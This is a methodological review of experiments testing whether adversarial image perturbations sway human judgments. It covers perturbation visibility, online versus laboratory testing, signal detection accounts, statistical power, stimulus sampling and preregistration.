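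This d measures people's preference between two perturbations, not their susceptibility to either, because neither version was a neutral control. Suppose the convolutional version of an omelette looks no more cat-like than the untouched photograph, and the self-attention version looks very slightly more cat-like. People who can see that difference could choose the self-attention version most of the time, even though its influence is small. They could also prefer it if both perturbations made the omelette look less cat-like and the convolutional one had the larger effect.

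The two comparisons are also hard to reconcile if both measure the same influence. The self-attention perturbations had an advantage of 1 point in separate tests, so we would expect a similarly small preference in the direct comparison, but the observed preference was more than ten times as large. Larger perturbations and higher-resolution images (384 pixels across instead of 256) may explain part of the gap. The rest may come from something that affects a direct comparison but has little to do with the target class.

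The visible structure of the perturbations is a possible explanation. Veerabadran and colleagues used an edge detector to count line-like elements and found more of them in the self-attention perturbations (d = 0.68). People's preference for the version with more edges tended to be stronger when the difference in edges was larger, but the correlation was only 0.16. The two kinds of picture did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast.

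The team favors the interpretation that self-attention networks represent images more as people do because they rely more on shape. On test pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the self-attention model classified by shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional model 41.7%. The edge results are equally consistent with this interpretation and with people treating any picture with clearer lines as a better example of whatever the question names. Experiment 4 dealt with such preferences by alternating the question, but Experiment 5 did not. Asking some participants which version looked *less* like a cat would have helped to separate the two explanations.

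### How often do people notice changes of this size?

It would be more surprising for people to be influenced by a change that nobody notices than by a visible pattern. Three more recent papers on other topics include tests of whether people can spot perturbations in this range. Their photographs and methods of computing the perturbation differed from those of Veerabadran and colleagues, so their results can only suggest how visible the 2023 perturbations were.

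Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran the largest test for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, a paper on training methods. They recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 bird pictures, either clean or perturbed with ε of 1, 2, 4 or 8. After seeing labelled examples, participants judged whether each picture was altered. They did poorly at ε = 1 and 2, but spotted most of the altered pictures at ε = 4 and more than 80% at ε = 8.

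For *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), researchers altered photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning to imitate a person. Twenty-six volunteers compared each altered face with its original and said which one was altered, or that the two were the same. They were correct on 35% of pairs at ε = 4, 60.8% at ε = 8 and 88.3% at ε = 16.

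The paper treats the 35% as chance performance, since choosing randomly among three answers gives 33%. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "the same" was always wrong, even though an honest participant who saw no difference would choose it. If people answered "the same" on 50 of every 100 pairs, the 35% would mean that they identified the altered face in 35 of the remaining 50, well above the 25 expected from guessing. Without a breakdown of the three answers, the result cannot show that changes at ε = 4 are invisible.

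*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that process images and text together, reports much lower rates. Participants judged 50 pictures one at a time, knowing that some might be altered. They flagged 27.4% of the altered pictures at ε = 8 and 42% at ε = 16, and wrongly flagged about 7% and 2% of the clean ones, respectively.

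In a second test for the same paper, ten people saw 40 pictures with ε = 16, ten from each of four attack methods, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one method and 30% from another, so perturbations with the same ε can differ greatly in how conspicuous they are. These percentages are not detection rates, because all 40 pictures were altered and having to pick 20 forced an average of 50%.

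At ε = 8, the three papers report detection rates of over 80%, about 61% and about 27%. Differences in the task, the photographs and the attack method probably explain some of this range. People find a change more easily when they can compare the picture side by side with the original, and labelled examples teach them what to look for.

Participants in the 2023 experiments saw two versions side by side for as long as they wished, which made differences easier to spot. At ε = 8 and 16, many of them probably could see that the versions differed. Visible lines or textures could give them a basis for a deliberate guess about which omelette was supposed to be more cat-like, even though they would not reveal the answer. Participants were much less likely to see a difference at ε = 2, so those trials are the best evidence for an influence that people do not notice, but the shift was only about 2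 points. A more direct test would ask the same participants whether they can see any difference between the images in the same pairs.

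## Do the setting, the viewing time and the task change the size of the effect?

In the 2018 experiment, people in a laboratory glimpsed one picture and named it. In most of the 2023 experiments, people at home compared two versions of a picture for as long as they liked. The setting, viewing time, task and perturbation size all changed together, so comparing the two sets of results cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The closest link between them is a small experiment in which 50 people named cats and dogs online without a time limit.

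Veerabadran's doctoral dissertation, *Comparing human and machine visual perception* (2024), includes the same experiments and gives a confidence interval for each perturbation size. The table uses one of these intervals and another for the cat and dog task, calculated from that task's published error rates and t-value.

| Experiment | Setting | Viewing time | Task | Adversarial against flipped (95% confidence interval) |
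|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, ε = 32 | Laboratory | 63 or 71 ms | Name one picture | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| Cat and dog, no time limit | Online | Unlimited | Name one picture | 1.7 to 7.5 points more errors |
| Experiment 3, ε = 16 | Online | Unlimited | Choose between two versions | 7 to 10 points above 50% |

The intervals overlap, but the rows do not all measure the same thing. The first two count extra mistakes when the right answer is one of the options. The last counts choices between two versions of a photograph that shows something other than what people were asked about.

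### Laboratory and home

The laboratory setup controlled viewing distance and display time. Participants sat 61 cm from the screen, so each picture covered 14.2 degrees of their visual field. Elsayed and colleagues checked the display time in a separate test with a photodiode, a light sensor, and found it was within 4 milliseconds of the intended value. They also used the known distance to decide how strongly to blur the outer parts of each picture before the networks processed it.

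At home, the same 15 cm picture would cover about 22 degrees of visual angle for someone sitting 40 cm away and 11 degrees for someone 80 cm away, so the fine lines of a perturbation would look twice as wide to the person sitting closer. Researchers who run studies online usually have to assume a typical screen and viewing distance. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) relies on such assumptions for its stated picture size of about 8 degrees.

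Veerabadran and colleagues excluded phones from their online experiments. They also computed each perturbation on altered copies of the image, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, widths down to half the original and shifts of up to a quarter of the width. Besides compensating for differences in where people sat, this variation may have made the perturbations influence people more. Elsayed and colleagues had already noticed that perturbations made to work from many viewpoints sometimes look more meaningful to people. In one earlier example, a cat picture altered to pass as a computer developed computer-like features.

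Brief displays are harder to run at home. An ordinary screen draws a new frame every 16.7 milliseconds, so it can show a picture for 50 or 67 milliseconds but not for 63, and an error of one frame changes the exposure by about a quarter. The software performs well. In tests of the online study builder *lab.js*, display durations were always as intended in Chrome and Safari, and never more than one frame off in Firefox. *The timing mega-study*, which compared programs for running experiments, also found online display durations fairly precise, although the best laboratory programs varied by less than a millisecond from trial to trial.

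Online testing affects response times more. *Assessing the reliability of web-based measurements of visual function* reports that web and laboratory timings can differ by more than about 80 milliseconds, so online researchers mostly compare conditions rather than rely on absolute times. The 2023 paired choices are a comparison of this kind and don't need precise timing.

People's behaviour is another source of noise, and *Realistic precision and accuracy of online experiment platforms, web browsers, and devices* gives it as a reason researchers hesitate to run masking experiments online. In *Catastrophic Child’s Play*, Ho, Leung and colleagues found even 350 milliseconds too short in a pilot on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. But brief viewing at home is possible, since Gaziv and colleagues showed pictures online for 200 milliseconds to participants who had passed a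 screening session of 100 easier trials. According to their supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, these participants misnamed only about 12% of clean pictures. They had nine answers to choose from, and the figure is corrected for inattention.

Veerabadran and colleagues relied on eight catch trials to remove careless participants. Someone who guesses throughout has a 1 in 256 chance of passing all eight. Someone who guesses on every fifth trial passes all eight 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so partly inattentive people remain in the data. The rule also removes some careful participants, because a person who slips on 2% of easy trials has a 15% chance of failing at least one catch trial. Random answers fall about equally on both versions of a picture, so they shrink the measured shift and are unlikely to create one.

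Both laboratory and online studies can use few people and many trials or many people and few trials, although the first design is often associated with laboratories and the second with the internet. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), participants worked on their own devices, some of them phones, and those who judged duck–rabbit pictures completed 300 trials each. The paper gives the usual reason for preferring many trials, which is to capture the biases within each observer. For *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), 14 people recruited online completed 1,100 trials each, which the researchers considered enough because the participants differed so little.

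### The cat and dog task without a time limit

Elsayed and colleagues used brief displays partly to limit feedback within the visual system. They wrote that people without a time limit are not fooled, which suggests that feedback or sideways connections in the brain matter for resisting these images. They proposed that these connections might make people more robust in general, or that people might still be vulnerable to perturbations that nobody can compute from networks without such connections.

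Their evidence about longer viewing was limited. It consisted of an invitation to readers to look at the printed examples and an email survey in which all 13 people recognised the adversarial spider when given more time. If 20% of people mistook it for a snake, a group of 13 would all get it right about 5% of the time. A result for one hand-picked picture is also weak evidence about the others. In *Adversarial examples for humans*, a talk recorded in December 2020, Elsayed (2021) called brief presentation key to the success of the first experiment.

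The online cat and dog task is a better test. Even with unlimited time, participants made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of flipped ones. If the perturbations misled people only when viewing was too brief for feedback processing, the 4.6-point difference should have disappeared.

Veerabadran and colleagues think this result supports the suspicion that the laboratory perturbations hid details that their flipped copies left clear. Extra time helps when someone saw a picture too briefly, but it cannot restore a detail that the picture no longer contains. If the perturbation partly hides the object, errors should therefore survive unlimited viewing. The team concludes only that hidden details may explain some of the laboratory effect. That part of the effect would have nothing to do with feedback.

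The errors could also persist because the perturbation adds dog-like features that people continue to see. Experiments 2 to 4 found an influence under unlimited viewing, and hidden details cannot explain the result of Experiment 4. So the cat and dog result is stronger evidence that brief viewing is unnecessary than that hidden details cause the errors. Showing the 2018 airplanes, perturbed towards "cat" or "dog", without a time limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

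The result also doesn't show how much the extra time helped. Across all three pairs of classes, the laboratory difference was about 6.5 points, 1.9 points more than in the online task, but that gap is uncertain by at least 4 points in either direction. Even if the gap is real, it could come from the setting or the participants.

### Why a small influence shows up in one task and not in another

In signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, each look at a picture gives the viewer noisy evidence for one answer or the other. A perturbation adds a little evidence for the target class, which changes the answer only when the evidence was already near the borderline. The same added evidence can therefore change the percentage of target-class answers by very different amounts.

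Suppose a perturbation is just strong enough for people to prefer it to a neutral copy 52% of the time. With the model's usual assumption of equal noise in both conditions, it would have these effects:

| Task | Without the influence | With the influence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a clear picture, unlimited time | 1% errors | 1.2% errors | 0.2 points |
| Naming a picture after a glimpse | 20% errors | 22% errors | 2 points |
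| Choosing between two versions | 50% choose the target | 52% choose the target | 2 points |

A person who has time to study a photograph of a cat is almost never close to undecided about what it shows, so the perturbation has an influence but rarely changes the answer. A brief display leaves people close to undecided on more trials. Asking them to choose between two versions of the same omelette photograph does this more directly, because the obvious content is identical in both and favours neither. Naming the image from nine categories is less sensitive when the right answer is on the list, since a push towards "dog" has to lift that answer above the right one and seven other wrong ones.

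Brief viewing could also have enlarged the measured effect in the cat and dog task by raising the baseline error rate, without making anyone more susceptible. Under the model, an influence that raises errors from 8.9% to 13.5% would raise them from 20% to about 27.5%. If people in the laboratory misnamed about 20% of the flipped pictures, which is an assumption and not a published figure, the same influence would have produced a difference of 7.5 points, slightly more than the 6.5 observed.

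The team's own experience fits this account. Elsayed said in the talk that the team changed the task because the effects of small perturbations had been really hard to measure when people named pictures without a time limit. In the published experiments, people who named single pictures made relatively few errors even at ε = 16, whereas paired choices shifted by 5 to 10 points at that size.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that this problem affects comparisons between people and machines in general. A researcher can read a machine's output directly, but people often know more than they report, so asking them to describe what they perceive can make them look less like the machine than they are. They tested adversarial speech, sound clips that speech-recognition software accepts as commands and that people reportedly hear as noise. Earlier researchers had asked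 listeners to write down the words and concluded that 0% understood them.

Lepori and Firestone made 54 such clips from familiar phrases and played each one forwards and backwards. Listeners who heard both versions and had to pick the one containing English were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other listeners, who heard one clip at a time and labelled it speech or non-speech, were right 62.2% of the time. Given that 62.2%, signal detection theory predicts about 67% in the paired task. The first paired result was above that prediction, and when Lepori and Firestone repeated the experiment, the result was below it, at 63.8%.

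This is good evidence that the task matters, but the comparison with images is limited. A program made the clips by removing features that the software did not need from real speech, so some of the speech was still there to hear, whereas a photograph of an omelette had no cat in it to begin with. A sensitive task makes a weak influence easier to detect, but it may still show no effect.

Lepori and Firestone added the single-clip experiment because people outside an experiment may not have two versions to compare. The same is true of photographs, so a 6-point shift between two versions of an omelette photo does not mean that 6% of people who see only one would describe it differently.

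Forcing an answer has a similar drawback, because it makes recognition hard to separate from lucky guesses. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), participants therefore had a "Cannot tell" button beside the ten category labels. In the paired-choice experiments, though, many participants felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. They would probably have pressed such a button often, and much of the small shift might have disappeared from the data.

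### Which causes can be separated

The clearest evidence that the task matters comes from changing the question. In a follow-up to Experiment 3 at ε = 16, Veerabadran and colleagues showed the same image pairs to three groups of 50 people online. One image in each pair was perturbed towards "cat" and the other carried a flipped copy of that perturbation. When asked which was more cat-like, people chose the first image 10 to 18 points above chance (95% confidence interval). When asked which was more truck-like, they chose it between 2 points below chance and 4 above. Only the question differed, so it must have caused the difference.

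The choice of classes probably matters too. In an early version of the paired task, described in Elsayed's talk, about 100 participants chose between a picture perturbed towards "cat" and one perturbed towards "dog". The shift in their choices was small and unreliable, but when the alternative was the flipped control, the shift was significant at every perturbation size, including ε = 2. Elsayed suggested that cats and dogs share too many features. This strengthens the concern that the published Experiment 4 tested only animals against objects.

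The difference between naming and paired choice also has a convincing explanation, because people did both tasks online at ε = 16 and the model predicts the direction of the difference. The size of the advantage is less certain, because naming errors and paired choices are measured on different scales.

The evidence on viewing time is less direct. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper suggested testing people with longer and shorter time limits, but the cat and dog task moved online when it dropped the limit, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of viewing time. Veerabadran and colleagues ran brief, masked versions of the paired task, but the main article gives no figures for them. Gaziv and colleagues found little change with longer viewing, but they used perturbations from robust networks, which affect people far more.

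The effect of the setting itself is unknown. Measuring it would require using the same pictures, task and display time in a laboratory and in people's homes, and neither the 2018 nor the 2023 article reports such a comparison.

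## Were the studies large enough to detect such small shifts?

Veerabadran and colleagues report that they used no statistical method to choose their sample size. They aimed for about 100 people per condition, in line with two earlier studies. In one of these, by Zhou and Firestone, participants mostly judged fooling images or visibly altered pictures. A sample large enough to detect effects of that kind may be too small to detect a 2-point shift, so the precedent is weak support for recruiting 100 per condition.

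### Which effect should the calculation assume?

An obvious check is to calculate observed power, which is the power a study would have if the true effect were the same size as the measured one. In Experiment 4 at ε = 2, the average shift was 3.45 times its standard error (t = 3.45). If the true shift were exactly that large, the t-values from repeated experiments would scatter around 3.45 with a standard deviation of about 1, and about 93% of them would exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance.

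That 93% is calculated from the t-value and adds no information to it. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, prove that observed power depends entirely on the p-value. For a test like this one, p = 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, whatever the sample size.

Hoenig and Heisey mainly object to using observed power to interpret results that are not significant. The 1-point difference between convolutional and self-attention perturbations (p = 0.062) is such a result. Its observed power of 46% follows from the p-value, so it adds no information. Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals instead, or an equivalence test, in which researchers first decide the largest difference they would call negligible. The 90% confidence interval for this difference reaches 1.9 points, so the two kinds of network would pass such a test only if researchers considered a difference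 that large negligible.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) fairly objects to blanket warnings, arguing that a power calculation is not automatically invalid because it was done after the data came in. Its validity depends on where the assumed effect comes from. The University of Texas' *COMMON MISTEAKS*, an online guide to statistical errors, points out that calculating power for the observed effect ignores which effect would matter in practice.

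Researchers have not agreed on the smallest shift that matters. If the aim is to find out whether people and networks share any sensitivity, even a 1-point shift would count. Veerabadran and colleagues also suggest that an influence too weak to matter for one person could matter if someone automated it on a large scale, but this sets no clear minimum either. It therefore makes sense to calculate power for shifts of several sizes.

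### How many people does a 2-point shift require?

To be significant, a result must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of repeated studies to pass that line, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so

people needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 7.85 / d².

At ε = 2, Experiments 2 and 4 both had a d of 0.18, or a shift of about 2 points. Detecting an effect of this size with 80% power takes 7.85 / 0.18², or about 242 people. Dujmović and colleagues put the number at 200 for the same d and power. The difference would disappear if they assumed a one-tailed test, which needs only about 191.

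The table shows the power of groups of different sizes, assuming the same noise in each person's score.

| People | 1-point shift (d = 0.09) | 2-point shift (d = 0.18) | 4-point shift (d = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 9% | 20% | 60% |
| 100 | 15% | 44% | 95% |
| 242 | 29% | 80% | over 99% |
| 389 | 43% | 94% | over 99% |

The 94% is not evidence for Experiment 2, because the d of 0.18 came from that experiment's 389 participants, which makes the 94% its observed power again. The figure is useful for planning a new experiment, but a careful planner would allow for the uncertainty in d. Averaging the three experiments at ε = 2 gives a d of about 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.24, assuming nobody took part twice. A new experiment would need about 465 people if d is 0.13 and about 136 if it is 0.24.

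The row for 100 people applies to tests of a single target class, or pair of classes, because each had its own group of about that size. A test of one class at ε = 2 would detect a 2-point shift less than half the time. The published tests of single classes avoid this problem by combining all four perturbation sizes, which gives a larger average shift and four times as many trials. But there are too few data to claim, for example, that cats produce an effect at ε = 2 and bottles do not. The early cat-against-dog version of the task that Elsayed described in his talk also had about 100 participants, so its unreliable result is weak evidence that those two classes have no effect.

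The 20% power figure for 38 people does not apply to the 2018 experiment, whose 38 participants saw much larger perturbations (ε = 32 or 40) in a different task. If the rise in errors had a standard deviation of about 14 points across people, as the 2023 summary implies, 35 people would give 80% power to detect an average rise of about 7 points, and 24 people would give the same power for a rise of about 8. Combining the three pairs of classes lowers the detectable rise to between 4 and 7 points, depending on how closely each person's scores on different pairs agree. The laboratory study was therefore large enough to detect an effect of roughly the size it reported, but too small to detect a rise of 2 or 3 points reliably.

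### More people or more trials

Running more trials per person can raise power, as can recruiting more people. In the invented experiment, going from 24 to 96 trials per person raised the d of a 2-point shift from about 0.2 to 0.4, on the assumption that people do not differ in how strongly they respond.

If they do differ, extra trials help less. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2021), in *Power contours*, give the general formula. With b for the standard deviation of people's underlying rates, T for the number of trials per person, and two possible answers chosen about equally often, it becomes

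standard deviation of scores = √(b² + 0.25 / T).

More trials reduce only the second term, the noise from guessing. The next table shows the number of people needed for 80% power to detect a 2-point shift, calculated from the formula.

| Trials per person | People do not differ | They differ by 5 points (b = 0.05) | They differ by 9 points (b = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 204 | 254 | 363 |
| 96 | 51 | 100 | 210 |
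| 400 | 12 | 61 | 171 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 54 | 164 |

In the first column, every combination comes to about 4,900 answers, so a researcher can use fewer people by giving each one proportionally more trials. (The formula understates the size of the smallest groups by two or three people.) In the last column, going from 96 to 1,000 trials per person reduces the number of people needed by only 46, because more trials measure each person more precisely but don't reduce the differences between people.

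The published results show how much people differed in the 2023 experiments. In Experiments 3 and 4, an average shift of 6 points with a d of about 0.6 means scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 5.1 points over 96 trials. The formula therefore gives a standard deviation of about 9 points for real differences between people. In Experiment 2, the same calculation gives only about 4 points.

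A spread of 9 points around an average of 6 is large, and could mean that most people responded a little and some a lot. The figures would also fit if a third of the people shifted by 18 points and everyone else guessed at random. Because the figures combine all perturbation sizes, that third may have noticed the larger perturbations and made deliberate guesses. Veerabadran and colleagues have published the individual answers, so another researcher could check this.

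Such differences also change d. Baker and colleagues reanalysed data from 504 people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and gradually learn that two of them pay better. Over 100 draws, players chose a good deck 54% of the time, 4 points above chance, with a d of 0.24. The shift in Experiment 2 was similar, about 4 points over 96 trials, but its d was about 0.6 because participants' underlying rates varied far less than the gamblers', which had a standard deviation of 15 points.

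Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, show how much the number of trials alone can change d. They used data from 1,020 people who decided as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were words. People answered 16 milliseconds faster on average when a related string was flashed just before the word. For the same people and the same effect, d was 0.19 when calculated from 20 words per person and 0.87 when calculated from all 420 words.

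So comparing d between studies with different numbers of trials is misleading, as is including such values in a meta-analysis without correcting for this. One solution, which Brysbaert and Stevens take from Westfall, Kenny and Judd, is to divide the effect by the standard deviation of single answers instead of that of people's averages. For the word task this gives 0.087, however many words each person sees. For a choice between two answers near 50%, the standard deviation of a single answer is 50 points, so a 2-point shift becomes 0.04 and a 6-point shift 0.12. These values are smaller than the published ones, but they depend on the size of the shift and not on the length of the session.

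The 2023 team could also have studied ε = 2 with fewer people by using it for all 96 of each person's scored trials, instead of about 24. About 100 people would then have given 80% power to detect a 2-point shift, if their underlying rates differed by 5 points.

### The photographs are a sample too

The claim is about adversarial images in general, so the photographs are a sample from a larger population, just as the participants are. Everything so far has treated only the participants as a sample and the photographs as fixed.

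Psychologists of language have discussed this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark argued that words differ from one another just as people do. An effect that holds for 20 chosen words may not hold for 20 others, even if everyone responded to the first 20 in the same way. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that tests that account only for differences between people can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. At the usual 5% threshold, at least half of all tests would then find an effect where none exists.

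The same could happen with pictures. Suppose perturbations have no average effect on people, but one version of each photograph happens to look a little more cat-like. These accidental shifts average zero over all possible photographs and have a standard deviation of 10 points. In a set of 96 image pairs, their average will typically miss zero by about 1 point. If 100 people each judge all 96 pairs, a test over people will report a significant shift in about 39% of experiments. With 1,000 people the figure rises to 76%, because the larger group measures the average accidental shift in that set more precisely.

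More people therefore cannot make up for too few photographs. If the true shifts of individual pictures have a standard deviation s and the experiment uses n pictures, the standard error of the average can never fall below

s / √n.

If the effect varies across pictures with a standard deviation (s) of 10 points, a study with 96 pictures has a standard error of at least about 1 point. Its power to detect a 2-point shift would then be at most 50%, even with an unlimited number of participants. Reaching 80% would take at least 196 pictures. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, describe this ceiling on power in general terms and warn that it can be low.

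The main tests in both studies of subtle perturbations support generalising to new people, but not to new images. In the 2023 article, the t-tests and F-tests compare scores averaged for each participant. The correlations between people and held-out networks use image pairs as units, but they test whether people and networks rank the pairs alike, not whether the average shift differs from zero. In the 2018 paper, Elsayed and colleagues averaged the answers over all participants or all trials. Tests on all trials don't account for the sampling of either people or images.

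Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that ignoring a second sample in this way can seriously bias a test. The size of the bias here depends on how much the shifts vary between pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) give no figure for this variation, but they found that some pictures influenced separate groups of participants, to varying degrees, so the variation is not all noise.

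The experiments were probably large enough to detect the average shifts of 4 to 6 points. Each seems to have used 384 image pairs at each perturbation size, 96 for each class or pair of classes. If the shift varied across image pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, this would add a standard error of about half a point to the average, or about 1 point if the same 96 photographs were used for every class.

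The margin for significance is smaller for the smallest perturbations. In Experiment 4 at ε = 2, the standard error over people was about 0.58 points. Allowing for a 10-point spread between 384 pairs raises it to about 0.77 and lowers the t-value from 3.45 to 2.6, which is still significant. The result would no longer be significant if the spread exceeded about 17 points, or about 11 with a correction for four tests. That much variation seems unlikely for perturbations that most people can barely see. The three experiments also differed in their pairings and partly in their photographs, so one unlucky set of pictures could not easily explain all three results.

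The classes themselves raise a harder problem, because there were only four classes or pairs in each experiment. A test that treats them as a random sample compares the average shift with the variation between the four class averages. The published F statistics give the t-value directly:

t = √(F for the overall shift / F for class), with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Experiment | t | p |
|---|---|---|
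| 2 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.07 |

By this stricter test, only Experiment 2 supports a claim about classes in general at the usual significance threshold. The test is weak because four averages give little information about how much classes vary. All twelve conditions also shifted choices in the predicted direction. Still, adding classes would have strengthened the evidence for the general claim more than adding people.

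A common remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates in one analysis how much the effect varies between people and how much between pictures. The uncertainty of the average effect then reflects both kinds of variation. Brysbaert and Stevens demonstrate the method on the word data.

Another option is resampling, in which a program draws a new group of participants at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and does the same with the image pairs. It then calculates the average shift from the drawn participants' answers to the drawn pairs. After several thousand rounds, the spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on who took part and which pictures they saw. The method tends to overstate the uncertainty a little, so it is a cautious check.

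Brysbaert and Stevens used a related procedure to estimate power. They repeatedly drew 40 people and 40 words from their large data set, fitted the model to each smaller set and simulated new results from the fitted model. The 16-millisecond effect, which was clear in the full data, reached significance only 41% of the time.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) recommends that replications use new pictures as well as new participants, and often more pictures than the original study had. Reusing the original pictures would carry over any chance bias in their selection.

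### Why significant results from small studies tend to be too large

Low power hides real effects and also inflates the ones that are found. A small study reaches significance only when its measured effect is large, so significant effects are on average larger than the true effects. If journals and researchers favor significant results, the literature will overstate effect sizes. Button and colleagues made this argument about neuroscience in 2013 and estimated that studies in the field typically had a power of only 8% to 30%, a figure that Baker and colleagues cite.

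If the true shift is 2 points and the noise matches that of the ε = 2 trials, a group of 38 people gets a significant result only when it measures a shift of at least 3.5 points. The average significant result is then 4.5 points, more than double the true shift. With 100 people the average significant result is 3.0 points, and with 389 it is 2.1.

Andrew Gelman and John Carlin (2014) call this an error of magnitude and distinguish it from an error of sign, in which a significant result has the opposite sign to the true effect. In the example with 38 people, about one significant result in 200 would have the wrong sign. Errors of sign become common only when power is much lower.

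The 2018 result may be somewhat exaggerated. If the laboratory perturbations truly raised errors by 4 points, the average significant result from a study of that design would be between about 4.5 and 6.4 points, depending on how closely one person's scores on different pairs agree. The measured 6.5 points would not be surprising. A true rise of 6.5 points would also explain the result, but a replication should plan for a smaller one.

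The 2-point shifts at ε = 2 are much less likely to be greatly exaggerated. If the true shift were only 1 point, an experiment with about 390 people would reach a t-value of 3.45 or more about 5% of the time. All three experiments reached it. With a true shift that small, the chance of this is about 1 in 10,000, unless the team ran many similar experiments and reported only the strongest.

### Can a few people be enough?

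Much of what scientists know about vision comes from experiments with two or three people, often members of the laboratory. Smith and Little (2018) defend this tradition in *Small is beautiful*, arguing that when each person completes enough trials to give a clear result alone, each person is a separate replication. Three people who all show the same effect therefore count as three successful experiments rather than one experiment with a tiny sample.

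One simulation had four people each complete 400 trials in every condition and varied how many of them had the effect. Testing each person separately detected the effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A test of the group average had nearly 100% power when all four had the effect, but only about 30% when even one of them did not. An average can also hide differences between people, which the separate tests reveal.

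The argument is sound for the kind of experiment Smith and Little use as examples, with precise measurements, practised observers and effects that are large compared with the noise in one person's data. They accept that the design does not suit every question. A reanalysis of eight data sets by Baker and colleagues supports part of the argument. In all eight, each person's measurements varied more from trial to trial than people differed from one another, so extra trials were useful. But the benefit levelled off in several of the data sets, sometimes after a few dozen trials.

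The 2018 study had few participants, and none of them was likely to provide a convincing replication alone. Suppose someone makes errors on 20% of flipped pictures and 26.5% of adversarial ones. Detecting that difference in one person with 80% power takes about 660 trials of each kind. The most active participant completed 950 trials in total, split among at least three conditions, so at most about 317 could have been adversarial. The study therefore depended on averaging over its participants, and 38 is a modest number for that.

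Detecting a 2-point shift in one person's paired choices would take about 4,900 trials. At five seconds each, that is nearly seven hours of choosing between almost identical pictures. Each trial should also use a new photograph, because people may remember their earlier answers and because repeating a few hundred photographs would bring back the limit on images. Even then, a handful of people could not represent a population that varies as much as the participants in Experiments 3 and 4 seem to have varied.

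A design between the two extremes would be more practical. Suppose that people differ by 5 points in their underlying rates and photographs differ by 10 points in their effects. A study of 200 people, each completing 96 trials at ε = 2 with images drawn from 400 photographs, would then have about 80% power to detect a 2-point shift in a test that generalises to new people and new photographs.

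## Were the analyses fixed in advance, and could choices in the analysis explain the results?

Power calculations assume that researchers planned one test and ran it. Researchers who can choose among several tests after seeing participants' answers will find false effects more often. If there is no effect and someone runs five independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Different analyses of the same answers overlap, so the real figure is usually lower, though still above 5%. A preregistration lets readers check the published analysis against the planned one.

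None of the five studies in the table reports a preregistration. Neither the conference paper on the 2018 laboratory study nor an earlier version, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), mentions one. A team may still have had an analysis plan that it did not report.

| Study | Preregistration | Reason given for the sample size | Public material |
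|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, 2018 | None reported | None reported | List of the photographs |
| Zhou and Firestone, 2019 | None reported | None reported | Data, code and materials |
| Dujmović and colleagues, 2020 | None reported | Power calculation | Data, scripts and stimuli |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023 | None reported | Similar to earlier studies | Participants' answers, list of the photographs |
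| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023 | None reported | None reported | Code |

The 2019 and 2020 data and the answers from Veerabadran and colleagues are on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where researchers can store data and register plans. Researchers can deposit data there after finishing the analysis, so a deposit is not a preregistration. The 2023 data statement covers every answer analysed in the article, so the deposit should include the laboratory answers from 2018.

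### Choices that stayed open in 2018

The laboratory procedure varied between sessions, and the paper leaves several decisions unexplained. They matter most for the comparison between adversarial and flipped pictures.

| Choice | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Pictures shown for 63 or 71 ms | Noise |
| 2,200 or 2,500 ms to answer after the last pattern | Mostly noise |
| Two ways of ordering the conditions | Noise |
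| 140 to 950 trials per person | Possible bias |
| Photographs with color cues removed | Possible bias in the size of the effect |
| Response times split into thirds | Possible bias, but only in the claims about speed |

An extra 8 milliseconds makes every picture in a session slightly easier to recognise, whether its perturbation is flipped or not, so it does not bias the comparison between them. The method of assigning conditions to trials does not bias the comparison either. In some sessions the computer drew each trial's condition at random, and in others it shuffled a list with equal numbers of each condition. With 300 trials and three conditions, random draws give about 100 trials per condition, typically within 8 or so, which makes the averages only slightly less precise.

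The results could depend on how the analysis treated trials where people didn't answer in time. People took longer over adversarial pictures, so they probably missed the deadline on those slightly more often. Counting these trials as errors would enlarge the apparent effect, while dropping them would probably shrink it, because slow answers tend to come from difficult pictures. But people had over two seconds to press one of two buttons, so they can't have missed many.

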